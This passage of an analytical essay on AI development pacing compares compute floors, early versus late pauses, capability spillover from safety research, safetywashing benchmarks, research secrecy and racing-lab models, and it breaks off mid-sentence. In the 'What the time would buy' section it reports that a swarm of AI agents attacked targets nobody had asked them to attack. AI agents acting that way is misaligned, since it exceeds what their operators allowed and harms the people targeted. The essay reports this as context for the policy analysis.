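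The rules use the available delay at different stages. Constant compute floors add most of their delay at low capability levels, which the AI Futures Project sees as a defect. It would rather slow down late in the takeoff, when haste is most dangerous and more capable AI systems can help with alignment. The lag and the ceiling both add more of their delay late.

Gan's scenario uses the project's own risk figures, but late delay does less well in it. Gan retuned the rules for each of ten assumptions about how safety research works, always with a 75 percent risk at full speed. The pause in this comparison moves research compute to safety work instead of to customers.

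| Rule | Change in probability of catastrophe, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Compute floors | falls by 15 to 71 |
| Pause with research compute moved to safety | falls by 21 to 68 |
| Lag on models used for research | from a rise of 12 to a fall of 36 |
| Monthly risk ceiling | from a rise of 24 to a fall of 74 |

The ceiling does best in the most favourable case and worst in the least favourable one. If safety research is weak, a company must wait a long time before its hazard falls below the ceiling. The ceiling requires exactly 12 months of delay at the fitted productivity, 25 months at half that productivity, and 52 months at a quarter of it. Late delay works well if safety research becomes more productive as models or compute grow, or if the danger continues after the takeoff.

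### What the time would buy

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues that companies should improve their models more slowly so that risk prevention can keep up. Slowing could allow another year or two for alignment, testing, and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model). Amodei considers the 2023 call for a pause premature. *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) recounts that Amodei compares alignment research on the models of that time to learning human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Those models could not act as coherent agents or deceive anyone.

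He changed his view of the timing because AI systems had begun to speed up the building of their successors and a swarm of AI agents had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. He also argues that safety researchers get much more done with current models than they could with earlier ones. If so, a month of delay allows more safety work now than it would have in 2023, and it might allow still more in another year.

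Lifland (2026), of the AI Futures Project, argues in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate an international slowdown. Under his plan, if the talks failed, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing the lead. An early pause might therefore extend the time available for a slowdown as well as use some of it, a possible benefit that Gan's fixed deadline leaves out. Amodei also wants slower progress but rejects a halt as "both infeasible and undesirable".

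### An early pause or a late one

As before, $w$ is the hazard per month of standing still, here at the moment the pause begins, and $m$ is the safety knowledge gained per month. Gan shows that a pause of $\delta$ months adds an exposure of

$$E = w\,\frac{1-e^{-m\delta}}{m}$$

The fraction is the effective length of the pause, which is shorter than $\delta$ because research makes each month of waiting a little safer than the one before. At the fitted yield, a 12-month pause adds as much danger as 7.5 months at the starting hazard. If research achieves nothing, the exposure is $w\delta$.

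The knowledge gained also lowers $A$, the hazard still ahead, so the total change is

$$\Delta H = E - (1-e^{-m\delta})\,A$$

This extends the value of a month to a pause of any length. It assumes that after the pause the company follows the same path it would have taken without one, only later. For a 12-month pause with safety research at its usual 5 percent of compute, Gan's formulas give the following results.

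| | Pause at the start | Pause at month 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure added | 0.018 | 0.38 |
| Later hazard removed | 0.89 | 0.68 |
| Probability of catastrophe over the takeoff | 40% | 67% |

The late pause is worse on both counts. The model in use at month 15 is about twenty times as dangerous to keep running as the one in use at the start, and less hazard remains for new knowledge to reduce. There is also a 29 percent chance that the catastrophe has already happened by then, which no later pause can undo.

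The effect of a pause also depends heavily on how the company uses its compute. If all of it serves customers, as in the AI Futures Project's simplest rule, safety learning continues at half its usual speed, and a year's pause at the start leaves a 57 percent risk. If the research compute goes to safety, learning is more than twice as fast as usual, and the same pause leaves a 15 percent risk. Pausing stops being worthwhile at month 14.8 in the first case and month 16.7 in the second.

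A late pause might still be better because stronger models may make safety research more productive and because knowledge about early models may go out of date as capability grows. Gan tested both possibilities for a 12-month pause that moves research compute to safety.

| Productivity of safety research by the end of takeoff | Knowledge that stays useful over the whole takeoff | Best month to start | Fall in risk, starting at once | Fall in risk, best start |
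|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | All | 0 | 60.2 points | 60.2 points |
| Tripled | All | 0 | 59.8 | 59.8 |
| Unchanged | Half | 2.1 | 44.4 | 44.4 |
| Tripled | Half | 9.2 | 44.8 | 47.9 |

A tripling of research productivity does not by itself justify waiting. If the company pauses at month 12, when research is 38 percent more productive than at the start, the better research removes an extra 0.07 of cumulative hazard after that date. But the company loses the 0.19 of protection that an early pause would have provided during the first year, and it adds 0.07 of exposure.

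The table also gives a reason to pause early when these facts are uncertain. In every row, pausing at the start leaves the risk at most about three percentage points higher than pausing at the best date. Waiting until month 9.2 can be a larger mistake, since it leaves a risk of about 24 percent instead of 15 if research does not improve and knowledge does not fade.

These results are for a full year of delay, and they weaken when the delay is shorter. In the row with tripled productivity and no loss of knowledge, a one-month pause removes slightly more hazard at month 12 than at the start (0.25 compared with 0.23). A year of early research already removes about 89 percent of later hazard, so more productive research could add little. A month of early research removes only 17 percent, so productivity matters more. A government that can pause for only a few weeks therefore has more reason to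 save its pause for later than one that can pause for a year.

A ceiling on monthly risk can also push the pause later. In the case with tripled productivity and half the knowledge lost, a ceiling of 0.15 a month allows the pause to start only between months 13.5 and 15.8. A year of earlier research would not protect the final models well enough, and by month 15.8 the company has already broken the ceiling. The best permitted start lowers total risk by 43.2 points, compared with 47.9 without the ceiling.

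### Learn first, then replay development

None of these pauses can meet the scenario's main ceiling of 0.0492 a month, because even a pause that started immediately would have to last more than 17 months. Gan proposes a different way to spend the 12 months, called learn-then-replay.

For the first year, all compute goes to safety research and capability stands still. The company then repeats the development path it would have followed at full speed. It needs a much smaller share of its compute to do so, because compute has kept growing. If $x_0$ is the usual research share, $\tau$ the length of the learning phase and $u$ the time since development resumed, then

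$$x_0\,e^{-G\tau}\,K(\tau+u) = x_0\,K(u)$$

The right side is the research compute of a company that never paused. The left side is the research compute of the late company, whose research share shrinks by the same factor that total compute $K$ has grown at the rate $G$. In the scenario, compute quadruples in a year, so 12.5 percent of it is as many chips as 50 percent was a year earlier. The late company reaches every capability level exactly 12 months behind schedule and can use the other 87.5 percent of its compute for safety research.

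Learn-then-replay stays under the ceiling only if the productivity of safety research is at least 0.69 of the fitted value. At that productivity, the learning year produces 1.96 units of safety knowledge and the 18 months of replay add 2.78. The total of 4.74 is just enough to bring the last and most dangerous step under the ceiling. The earlier calculation showed that no policy can meet both the ceiling and the one-year limit if productivity is below 0.57 of the fitted value.

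Most of the gap between 0.57 and 0.69 comes from step hazard. The floor of 0.57 counts only the danger of running the final model. A company still advancing at full pace also faces an equal step hazard, so it needs enough extra knowledge to halve the total hazard. The rest of the gap comes from the compute that development uses. For values between the two figures, Gan's bounds neither provide a policy nor rule one out.

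At 0.69 times the fitted productivity, learn-then-replay leaves an 8 percent probability of catastrophe, compared with 75 percent for the fitted full-speed path. Customers receive nothing until the takeoff ends at month 30, so they lose all of the first two years' service and 13 percent of the value of five years' service. Gan leaves out how a company would pay for its chips during 30 months without customers. Versions that withhold less service from customers require safety research to be more productive.

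| Version | Lowest productivity at which it works | Service lost over five years | Risk at the fitted productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months of learning, then all spare compute to safety | 0.69 | 13% | 2% |
| 12 months of learning, then 5% of compute to safety | 1.08 | 4.7% | 9% |
| 7.5 months of learning, then 40% of compute to safety | 1.00 | 4.1% | 8% |

The 7.5-month version costs less and uses less of the American lead, but it fits within that lead only if the lead is near the top of its four-to-eight-month range. It also has no margin for error, because the last step exceeds the ceiling if research is slightly less productive than the fitted value.

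All versions depend on early knowledge continuing to protect later models. If half the knowledge fades over the takeoff, learn-then-replay needs productivity of 2.2 times the floor instead of 1.2 times. If research productivity instead triples as models improve, the ratio is 2.9, because the floor allows for learning at the final rate throughout, while most learning under learn-then-replay happens with a weak model.

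### Moving fast and pausing at the end

Bostrom recommends the opposite order, "swift to harbor, slow to berth", in which developers move quickly to the point where they could deploy AGI and then pause briefly before they do. His argument uses a multiphase model in which the rate of safety progress depends on whether the system exists yet. In one version, AGI is five years away and the risk of a catastrophic launch falls as follows.

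| Stage | Length | Fall in launch risk per year |
|---|---|---|
| Before AGI is possible | 5 years | 5% |
| First months with the actual system | 0.3 years | 70% |
| Continued work on the system | 1 year | 25% |
| Easier problems used up | 5 years | 5% |
| Slow basic research | Indefinite | 2% |

The burst of progress comes from having the real system to study. Researchers can run it in confinement, look for ways it fails, and use it to speed up their own work. The first 3.6 months cut the launch risk by 30 percent, and the following year by another 25 percent. After that, each year of waiting adds little safety, while people keep dying of disease and old age.

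The best pause therefore tends to end when one of the fast stages ends. If the risk today is 5 percent, the best pause in the model lasts 3.6 months after AGI becomes possible. It lasts 9.4 months at 20 percent, 1.3 years at 50 percent, and five years at 95 percent. If the planner could also choose how fast to reach AGI, then at a risk of 50 percent it would skip the five slow years entirely and still pause for 1.3 years, launching five years earlier. With the stages in the table, this raises the risk at launch from about 20 to 26 percent. Bostrom's planner accepts the increase because launching earlier spares people five years of ordinary mortality. At a risk of 80 percent, the planner no longer hurries to reach AGI.

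Bostrom also lets developers test the system during the pause, with a new test each time safety work has cut the risk by another fifth. The planner launches early if the system keeps passing and waits longer if it fails. In one version, testing delays the average launch by more than a year and lowers the average launch risk from 22.9 to 20.6 percent. In another, it brings the launch forward by two years and raises the risk by 1.5 percentage points. The planner is better off in both because it mainly delays the systems that need it.

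Bostrom warns that a badly run pause can do more harm than good. It may drive development underground or into military programmes, lead some treaty signatories to cheat, or turn into a permanent ban. It may also create a compute overhang. Pausing too early may look pointless and make people less willing to pause again when it matters. The AI Futures Project, by contrast, argues that political considerations favour early pacing, because it sets a precedent and helps regulators learn how to do it, and because a government that plans to wait may change its mind or fail to notice when the time has come.

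The most attractive pause that Bostrom considers is one in which the leading developer uses up its own lead. It needs no new regulator and ends automatically when a competitor catches up. It also allows the least time, since Bostrom puts any developer's present lead at a few months.

### Where the two answers part

Part of the disagreement is about whether safety research needs the advanced system. Bostrom's fastest rate of safety progress, 70 percent a year, is about 9.5 percent a month, close to the 8.3 percent that Gan assumes throughout the takeoff. Bostrom's rate before AGI, 5 percent a year, is only 0.4 percent a month, about a twentieth of Gan's. If research were that slow at the start of Gan's takeoff, a year's pause then would lower the risk only from 75 to 74 percent. A 3.6-month pause at month 15, with Bostrom's fastest rate, would lower it to 71 percent. Under those assumptions,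 a short late pause lowers the risk more than a long early one.

The two proposals may be closer than they look, though, because they measure timing from different starting points. Gan's early pause comes after AI has automated software engineering, when AI might already be advanced enough for the burst of progress to begin. The AI Futures Project is confident that aggressive pacing should start around that milestone, but its members disagree about whether to start today.

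*On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, an essay by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, argues that even if AI systems do most or all of the alignment work, it still matters how much time they have. Having AI systems that can do this work therefore does not remove the need for a pause, but it affects when a pause would help most.

Bostrom's main model assumes a finished system is harmless until launch, whereas in Gan's scenario the company runs dangerous models throughout. At month 17 of that takeoff, a month of research would have to remove 24 percent of later hazard to make up for the exposure, but Bostrom's fastest rate removes 9.5 percent. Pausing that late would be worthwhile only if confinement cut the danger of the waiting system by about two thirds. Bostrom does consider a world that becomes more dangerous once AGI is possible. In one version, doubling the death rate during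 the pause shortens the best wait from 1.3 years to 6.6 months.

The best time to pause also depends on how much danger remains afterward, since a pause can only reduce danger still to come. Gan's baseline assumes that the danger ends when AI outperforms top human experts, so by just before that point, almost all of it has passed. If most of the danger comes from deploying the finished system, as Bostrom assumes, nearly all of it still lies ahead at that point.

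Critics have objected most strongly to Bostrom's choice of whose welfare counts. The analysis considers only people alive now and measures their interests in quality-adjusted years of life. In the discussion below Bostrom's post, the AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit objected that living people also want their children to be happy and the world not to end. Another commenter pointed out that earlier generations, reasoning the same way, would have risked everything for slim chances of immortality, and humanity would probably have died out long ago. A further objection arises from a footnote in the paper that allows the risk to stand for the fraction of people who die. On that reading, the simplest model implies that it would be acceptable to kill 97 percent of humanity to give the other 3 percent very long lives. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, calls the accelerationism he finds in the paper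 "abhorrent".

Bostrom replied that the view is one part of a fuller ethics and that he does not endorse it as the whole. He also noted that concern for other people can favor either delay or speed, because people who want their grandchildren to live also want their parents to live. The paper says that its analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

If progress can be slowed for only one year, the choice of whose welfare counts makes less difference than the argument suggests. Bostrom's 40 years of remaining life correspond to a constant death rate of 2.5 percent a year, but the 170,000 deaths a day that he cites amount to only about 0.8 percent of the world's population a year. The model therefore overstates the share of people who would die during a short delay about threefold. In Gan's scenario, a year's pause at the start lowers the risk from 75 to 40 percent. If the catastrophe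 would kill everyone, even a planner who cares only about living people should accept that pause. If the risk at full speed is 5 percent, the pause still lowers it by three points while 0.8 percent of people die, although discounting the future at 3 percent a year would roughly cancel the gain.

The choice matters far more for the many years of slowdown that Lifland wants. If launch risk starts at 50 percent and falls by a tenth of its value each year, the best launch time in Bostrom's simplest timing model is after 9.4 years, when the risk is about 19 percent. A planner who cares only about preventing human extinction, and who faces a 0.1 percent yearly chance of it from other causes, would wait nearly 40 years, as in the earlier example of a finished system.

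## What if safety research also speeds up capabilities?

When safety research also speeds up capabilities, safety researchers have less time to work. Researchers often defend projects with this spillover by arguing that a project does more good than harm if it advances alignment (getting AI systems to act as people intend) more than it advances capabilities. In 2022 Nate Soares, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies AI risk, answered with a toy model in which a project advances alignment far more than capabilities and is still a disaster.

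### Work that nobody can hurry

Suppose that aligning an AGI takes 1,000 person-years of research. Researchers can do 900 of them in parallel, so 180 people would need five years. The other 100 form four serial tracks, each of which takes 25 years however many people join it. If AGI is 26 years away, the four tracks finish with a year to spare. Suppose a project then completes all 900 parallel person-years but brings AGI two years closer. It has done nine tenths of the work, but AGI will now arrive a year before any of the four tracks can finish.

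The ratio misleads here because it adds serial and parallel work together, even though no amount of parallel work can make up for a lost year of serial work. Soares thinks serial work is the bottleneck in alignment, so a project that trades serial time for parallel work gives up the scarcer of the two.

Soares thinks research is more parallel the closer it stays to observing how present systems behave, since many people can make such observations at once. He thinks finding the right concepts for thinking about minds is more serial. He argues that mathematics and quantum physics sometimes had to train a new generation on a partly correct framework before anyone could move beyond it. He is therefore more tolerant of theoretical work that also speeds up capabilities, since it uses serial time to make serial progress. He also thinks theorists are less likely to publish results that break performance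 records.

Some capability researchers plan to press on until dangerous systems exist, then stop and study them. Soares doubts they will have much time for that, because several groups tend to make the same discovery at about the same time, researchers publish most of their key ideas, and companies are bad at keeping the rest secret. Even if thousands of talented people then joined the effort, they could not finish three rounds of conceptual change in five years.

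The model has a sharp cliff because it assumes a known arrival date. If the arrival hazard is instead a constant 5 percent a year, the chance of getting at least 25 years is 29 percent, and a project that brings every possible date forward by two years lowers it to 26 percent. Such a project is worth doing if it raises the chance that the parallel work is ready by more than about a tenth of its current level, for example from 50 to 56 percent. A project that moves the date by a month only has to raise that chance by 0.4 percent of its current level. Both thresholds assume that the two chances are independent. Spillover still reduces the chance of having enough serial time, but a small amount no longer guarantees failure.

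### Replies to the serial-time argument

Capability research may have serial steps too. If so, spillover brings arrival forward only when it helps with those steps, and a safety project that also does a bit of parallel capability work hardly moves the date. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, gives an economic reason to expect such limits. Doubling all of a factory's inputs can at least double its output, but two research teams doing the same work achieve little more than one, because everybody can use the same copy of an idea.

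*Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, another version of the report, models useful research effort as either the raw input of labour and compute or the amount of input that existing methods for dividing, coordinating and recombining work can absorb, whichever is smaller. When the second quantity is smaller, adding labour and compute doesn't speed up research, but software that lets many AI agents work as a team does. A safety method that made large teams of agents reliable might therefore loosen the limit on capability research and bring arrival forward by far more than the size of the project would suggest.

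Another reply is that alignment may not need a complete theory. A practical craft might be good enough for systems up to some level of ability, and researchers could use those systems to work out how to align the next ones. One reader of Soares's argument called this "alignment escape velocity" and said it works only if the craft stays ahead of capabilities, probably through an agreement among developers not to build systems they cannot yet align. Then the 25-year tracks may never be necessary. Soares's colleagues answered that nobody yet knows even in principle how to solve the problem, so it is not the kind of engineering task that a large workforce can speed up.

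Nobody can be sure in advance which work is serial. Researchers may need parallel experiments to learn which conceptual problems matter. If so, a field that neglected those experiments might spend its years of serial work on the wrong problems.

The most practical reply is that almost everything people do affects when AI arrives, but most projects barely change the date. A reader who made this point asked Soares for numbers.

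### A break-even rule

In the general rule for effort, spillover enters through the term $h_u(Q-V)$, and Gan's takeoff scenario makes it possible to put a size on it. Suppose a project removes a share $q$ of all later catastrophe hazard and also brings arrival forward by $D$ months. Let $A$ be the cumulative hazard still ahead and $v$ the value of a month, as before. One more month of delay then removes a net share $n = v/A$ of the hazard ahead. A delay of $D$ months multiplies that hazard by about $e^{-nD}$, so losing $D$ months multiplies it by $e^{nD}$. The project lowers the total risk if

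$$(1-q)\,e^{nD} < 1, \qquad\text{that is, if}\qquad q > 1-e^{-nD}$$

In the scenario, a 12-month pause at the start of the takeoff lowers the cumulative hazard from 1.386 to 0.511, so $n$ averages $\ln(1.386/0.511)/12$, or 8.3 percent a month. This figure applies to a project that removes months from the quiet period at the start. If spillover instead speeds up capability research throughout the takeoff, a lost month is worth 0.083 out of 1.386, or 6.0 percent. The table gives the share of later hazard that a project must remove to break even.

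| Arrival comes earlier by | 1 week | 1 month | 3 months | 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Months lost at the start ($n$ = 8.3%) | 1.9% | 8.0% | 22% | 39% |
| Research faster throughout ($n$ = 6.0%) | 1.4% | 5.8% | 16% | 30% |

To make up for bringing arrival forward by a week, a project must achieve about as much as the developer's entire safety programme does in a week. A small team would find this hard, though a real breakthrough would easily be enough.

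One of Gan's runs gives a rough check on the larger numbers. When a developer raises the research share from 50 to 95 percent, the takeoff ends 3.4 months sooner and the probability of catastrophe rises from 75 to 81 percent. To undo that rise, a project would have to remove about a sixth of the hazard, which is close to the 18 percent given by the rule with $n$ at 6.0 percent.

Exposure makes $n$ smaller as the takeoff goes on. In the earlier notation $n$ equals $m - w/A$, which starts at 8.4 percent and falls to 7.2 percent at month 12 and 3.7 percent at month 15. Once a month of delay adds risk, just before month 16, spillover counts in a project's favour. (That conclusion depends on the assumption that the danger ends at arrival.)

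The break-even shares are as sensitive as the fitted yield to the AI Futures Project's judgment of the risk under the safety-case regime. They do not depend on the overall level of danger, because dividing every hazard by ten would leave $n$ unchanged.

### The case of training from human feedback

The best-known dispute about spillover concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's answers and training steers the model towards answers like those they rate highly. Paul Christiano, in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, defends his work on the method at OpenAI between 2017 and 2020. He argues that researchers need to try the basic solution before they can show where it fails, and that more ambitious ideas, such as having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge, use the same machinery. He also argues that the work taught safety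 researchers how to turn theory into working systems.

Christiano thinks the spillover was small because training a model to imitate good answers works nearly as well, and somebody would have developed RLHF before long. His "wild" guess is that his work sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent over those years and brought powerful AI closer by a few days. The two figures are consistent, since 0.3 percent of three years is about three days.

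A commenter put the effect far higher, arguing that ChatGPT differed from the earlier GPT-3 mainly in its use of RLHF, and that its success set off a race between Google and Microsoft that brought about $10 billion of extra investment in capabilities. The commenter added that no other lab focused on capabilities had built its own RLHF training process by then, except Anthropic, which employed many of the same people. Christiano replied that ChatGPT succeeded because ordinary people could easily talk to it, and because the public had badly underestimated language models, which was going to change anyway. He then accepted the $10 billion figure, put it at perhaps 2 to 5 percent of total AI investment, and guessed that an increase of that size might bring AGI closer by one to two weeks.

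The argument over billions of dollars is thus about whether RLHF research sped up AI by days or by weeks. Under the break-even rule, a three-day speedup requires a 0.8 percent cut in later hazard, and a two-week speedup requires a 3.7 percent cut. Whether RLHF research achieved that depends mostly on whether training from human ratings can lead to safer AI. Christiano grants that if the whole approach cannot work, most of the claimed benefits disappear and the case against his research is strong.

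It also matters which week is lost. Christiano points out that few people were working to reduce AI risk in 2018, so losing a week from that period matters little. This is right if the safety field grows in response to AI progress, because every later stage of its growth then comes a week earlier too. If the field instead grows with the calendar, as new students finish their training, an earlier arrival removes the last and most productive week.

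*Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, by members of the AI safety company Conjecture, rejects two defences of such work: that others would soon do the same thing, and that researchers should draw out the full abilities of existing systems early so that nobody is surprised later. Christiano uses a version of the second defence, about capability overhang. He would rather see transformative AI come from a training run that costs 10 billion dollars than from one that costs 1 billion, because a field that has already spent heavily has less room for a sudden jump. Conjecture answers that slow discovery protects people. For example, chain-of-thought prompting (asking a model to write out its reasoning) stayed within a small circle for a few years, and labs began training models to do it only once it was widely known.

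Conjecture also argues that small early gains compound into large later ones. Capability does compound, but the time saved need not grow with it. If the speed of progress depends only on the current level of capability, a discovery worth one week of progress puts the field where it would have been a week later, so every later milestone comes one week sooner. In Gan's takeoff model the effect on the end date is smaller, because progress also depends on a stock of chips that grows with the calendar. By Gan's equations, a jump worth a month of progress at the start brings the end forward by only 11 days. A discovery moves the date by more than the progress it represents if it attracts investment that would not otherwise have come, which is why the dispute about ChatGPT was about investment.

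### When a regulator can use the time that spillover saves

Gan's study of compute allocation concludes that spillover can be a resource, which looks like the opposite of Soares's conclusion. The study considers 13 ways safety research might work, consisting of a fitted baseline, nine variants that each change one feature of it, and three that combine several changes. The features include how productive safety research is, how much of its knowledge carries over to stronger models, whether it benefits from a growing stock of chips, and whether danger continues after arrival. Three of the 13 include capability spillover, with five units of safety compute speeding up capabilities as much as one unit of research compute. The AI Futures Project assumed the same ratio for its compute floors.

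The regulator in this exercise must commit to constant compute shares before knowing which of the 13 is true. Gan defines a rule's regret as the probability of catastrophe under that rule minus the probability under the best constant rule for someone who knew the truth, and chooses the rule with the smallest worst-case regret. At the 11.5 percent service budget, with customers able to use all the compute that arrival frees, this rule gives 50 percent of compute to capability research, 14.5 percent to safety and 35.5 percent to customers.

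| How safety research works | Risk under the fixed rule | Risk under the best rule for that case |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted baseline | 58.1% | 58.1% |
| A quarter as productive | 96.8% | 96.8% |
| Benefits from growing compute | 35.2% | 35.2% |
| Baseline with spillover | 58.7% | 53.2% |
| Benefits from growing compute, with spillover | 36.2% | 30.3% |
| Weak, partly lost on stronger models, with spillover | 98.1% | 97.8% |

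In the ten cases without spillover, committing in advance loses at most the 0.28 percentage points mentioned earlier. With spillover, the worst regret is 5.9 points at the 11.5 percent budget and 7.8 points at the largest budget. Knowing in advance whether spillover is present would eliminate the 5.9 points of regret, but knowing whether safety research is weak would not reduce it. The exercise assumes this knowledge is free and perfect, so it does not show how much a regulator should pay for it.

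Spillover does little damage, despite the regret. Under the fixed rule, it raises the risk by only 0.6 points, from 58.1 to 58.7 percent. The extra 9.5 points of safety compute speed up capabilities as much as 1.9 extra points of research compute would, which by Gan's equations ends the takeoff about six days early. The earlier arrival adds 1.7 percent to the cumulative hazard, while the extra safety work has removed 37 percent of it. Even if safety compute sped up capabilities as much as research compute does, the takeoff would end less than a month early, and the loss would be about 7 percent by the rule above.

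Most of the regret is a missed opportunity. Customers get better models and the freed compute six days sooner, which is worth about three weeks of average service, or a third of the service budget. A regulator who knew this would move roughly three more points of compute from customers to safety without exceeding the budget. The regulator could also cut capability research by 1.9 points and use that compute elsewhere while keeping the original schedule.

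For Soares, the days by which spillover brings AI forward are lost to safety, whereas Gan's regulator can turn them into more safety work. This is partly because Gan's regulator sets the research share, so it can cancel any unwanted acceleration. An individual researcher who publishes a useful method cannot make the companies that adopt it slow down again. Another difference is that in Gan's model more compute for safety always produces more knowledge, whereas for Soares no amount of compute shortens a 25-year track. In terms of control over the date, a researcher today is much closer to the position Soares describes.

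### Avoiding and measuring the side effects

In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) note that more intelligent models can be safer in some ways and more dangerous in others. They therefore argue that safety research should improve safety more than ordinary progress would have, and that careful researchers should aim for almost no effect on general capabilities. They ask researchers to test a new method on both a safety measure and measures that track general ability, such as accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image recognition test.

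The paper's example is anomaly detection, or noticing unfamiliar inputs. Models with higher ImageNet accuracy are usually better at it, but some methods improve detection without raising accuracy. Training on user preferences does much worse by this standard, because users prefer smarter models. For the same reason, the paper recommends working on whether a model states its real beliefs and confidence, not just on whether its answers are correct.

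Hendrycks and Mazeika also respond to the claim that studying some safety problems requires more capable models. They say that many neglected problems don't, and that safety researchers can let others advance capabilities and then use the results. Unlike a good ratio, the strict norm protects serial time. But it would discourage a method that removed a tenth of later hazard and brought arrival forward by three days, even though the break-even rule would easily accept it.

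A pair of test scores can also miss the kind of spillover that mattered for ChatGPT. Christiano says that RLHF sped up progress mainly by making models more useful, but did little for the abilities that make AI dangerous. A method could leave every capability score unchanged and still bring AI's arrival forward by attracting customers and investors.

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested how closely safety and capability scores move together. They combined 26 chat models' results on a dozen reasoning and knowledge tests into one capability score per model, which captured 71 percent of the variation in those results. They then calculated how closely the models' ranking by that score matched their ranking on each safety benchmark. In the table, a higher safety score always means a safer model.

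| What the safety benchmark tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Knowledge of everyday ethics | 82% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | 81% |
| Conversation that people prefer | 79% |
| Hard science questions, used in research on supervising stronger AI | 78% |
| Confidence that matches accuracy | 20% |
| Resisting prompts written to defeat safeguards | −28% to −43% |
| Not flattering the user by repeating their opinion | −67% |
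| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −88% |

General capability tests correlated with each other at 67.5 percent on average, so the benchmarks in the first four rows behaved like further capability tests. About half of the safety benchmarks in the study behaved this way. Ren and colleagues use "safetywashing" to mean presenting a capability gain as a safety gain, and they found that verbal arguments poorly predicted which benchmarks would allow it. The choice of formula alone can make it possible. One common measure of how well a model judges its own confidence had a 96 percent correlation with accuracy, because its formula partly measures accuracy, compared with 20 percent for the measure in the table.

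A high correlation counts against a project on both sides of the break-even rule. If larger models gain the property anyway, work on it removes little hazard that would otherwise have remained, and a technique that raises the score may only be making the model more capable. A negative correlation indicates that the problem grows as models improve, so work on it is less likely to duplicate what progress would have done. The study cannot be used to estimate how many days a given project takes off the arrival date, because it compares different models, not one model before and after a change.

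The results also come from models released by mid-2024, including Llama-3 70B, and Ren and colleagues recommend repeating the measurements as training methods change. They suggest that some older tests of resistance to misleading inputs may once have measured something distinct from general ability, but by 2024 scores on those tests largely followed it.

### The cost of keeping results secret

Researchers who cannot avoid spillover can still withhold their results. MIRI announced in 2018 that most of its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default", meaning staff would publish a result only after specifically deciding to. *I Would Have Solved Alignment, But I Was Worried*, an essay against this kind of caution, quotes the policy and a later comment by someone involved that "we were overly cautious with infosec". The worry had been that a way of thinking useful for both alignment and capabilities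 would spread from MIRI to other alignment researchers, and from them to OpenAI. That person thought MIRI had too little evidence for this and should have shared more.

The essay argues that secrecy weakens alignment research. Researchers avoid promising topics because any serious idea about aligning a general intelligence is likely to reveal something about how to build one. They also stop talking freely to each other, and the people who build the most advanced systems never see the work. In return, AI progress slows slightly.

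A reader of the essay defended a narrower form of secrecy, for ideas that anybody who builds AGI will have to discover. The reader argued that keeping such an idea quiet loses little, because a researcher who has it early can work on what follows from it privately and discuss it openly once others have found it. The reader preferred to decide case by case, but admitted to never knowing whether the decisions were right.

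The break-even rule also applies to publication. A result that would remove 2 percent of later hazard if companies used it is worth publishing unless doing so would bring AI's arrival forward by more than about a week. Secrecy gives up the entire benefit of techniques that work only when developers adopt them. It gives up the least when the result is an insight that the researcher can keep using in private.

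## How do competing developers respond when safety improves or one of them slows?

Publishing a safety result can also change how fast companies choose to develop AI. In the calculations so far, one planner picks the speed of development, and rivals appear only as a deadline. When several developers each pick their own speed, nobody chooses the arrival date, and a safety gain or one developer's decision to slow down gives the others a reason to change pace.

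### Winning by being less careful

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modeled a simple race to build AI. Each of $n$ teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and $\mu$, and each chooses a level of safety $s$ between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds AI first. That team succeeds with probability $s$ and otherwise causes a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and disaster is worth 0 to everybody. A rival's success is worth $1-e$, where $e$ is the enmity between teams, so at $e = 1$ a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

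Suppose nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount $\varepsilon$ raises its chance of winning by $\varepsilon/\mu$, and winning instead of losing is worth $se$. But it also makes its own victory more dangerous, which costs $\varepsilon$ times its $1/n$ chance of winning. Teams cut safety until the two effects balance:

$$\frac{se}{\mu} = \frac1n, \qquad\text{so}\qquad s = \frac{\mu}{en}$$

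If the formula gives more than 1, teams take every precaution. More teams and more enmity reduce safety, while a large $\mu$ increases it, because cutting precautions gives a team little advantage when skill varies widely.

Teams may also know their own capability, or everybody's. With $\mu = 2$, the paper's formulas give these probabilities of disaster.

| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everybody knows all of them |
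|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

The risk is lowest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. A team that knows it is weak can win only by cutting back on safety. When all capabilities are public, the strongest team cuts back only as much as it must to beat the runner-up, so the risk is highest when the two are nearly tied. Public knowledge can still be safer than private knowledge. With two teams, enmity of 0.5 and $\mu = 1$, the risk is 42 percent when every team knows all capabilities and 56 percent when each team knows only its own.

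The model does not include calendar time, so we can use it to work out which developer builds AI first and how careful that developer was, but not how much sooner AI arrives because of the race.

### When does a racing lab accept a month of delay?

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan puts three competing labs into the takeoff scenario, so that their choices determine dates. Each lab $n$ picks a constant research share $x_n$, which fixes its arrival date $T(x_n)$. All of them keep 5 percent of compute in safety research. A catastrophe at any lab ruins every lab, and each contributes $1/N$ of the industry's cumulative hazard, where $N$ is the number of labs. A surviving lab has an enterprise value $B$, and one of them also wins a prize $\Pi$ for commercial leadership. The chance that lab $n$ wins the prize is

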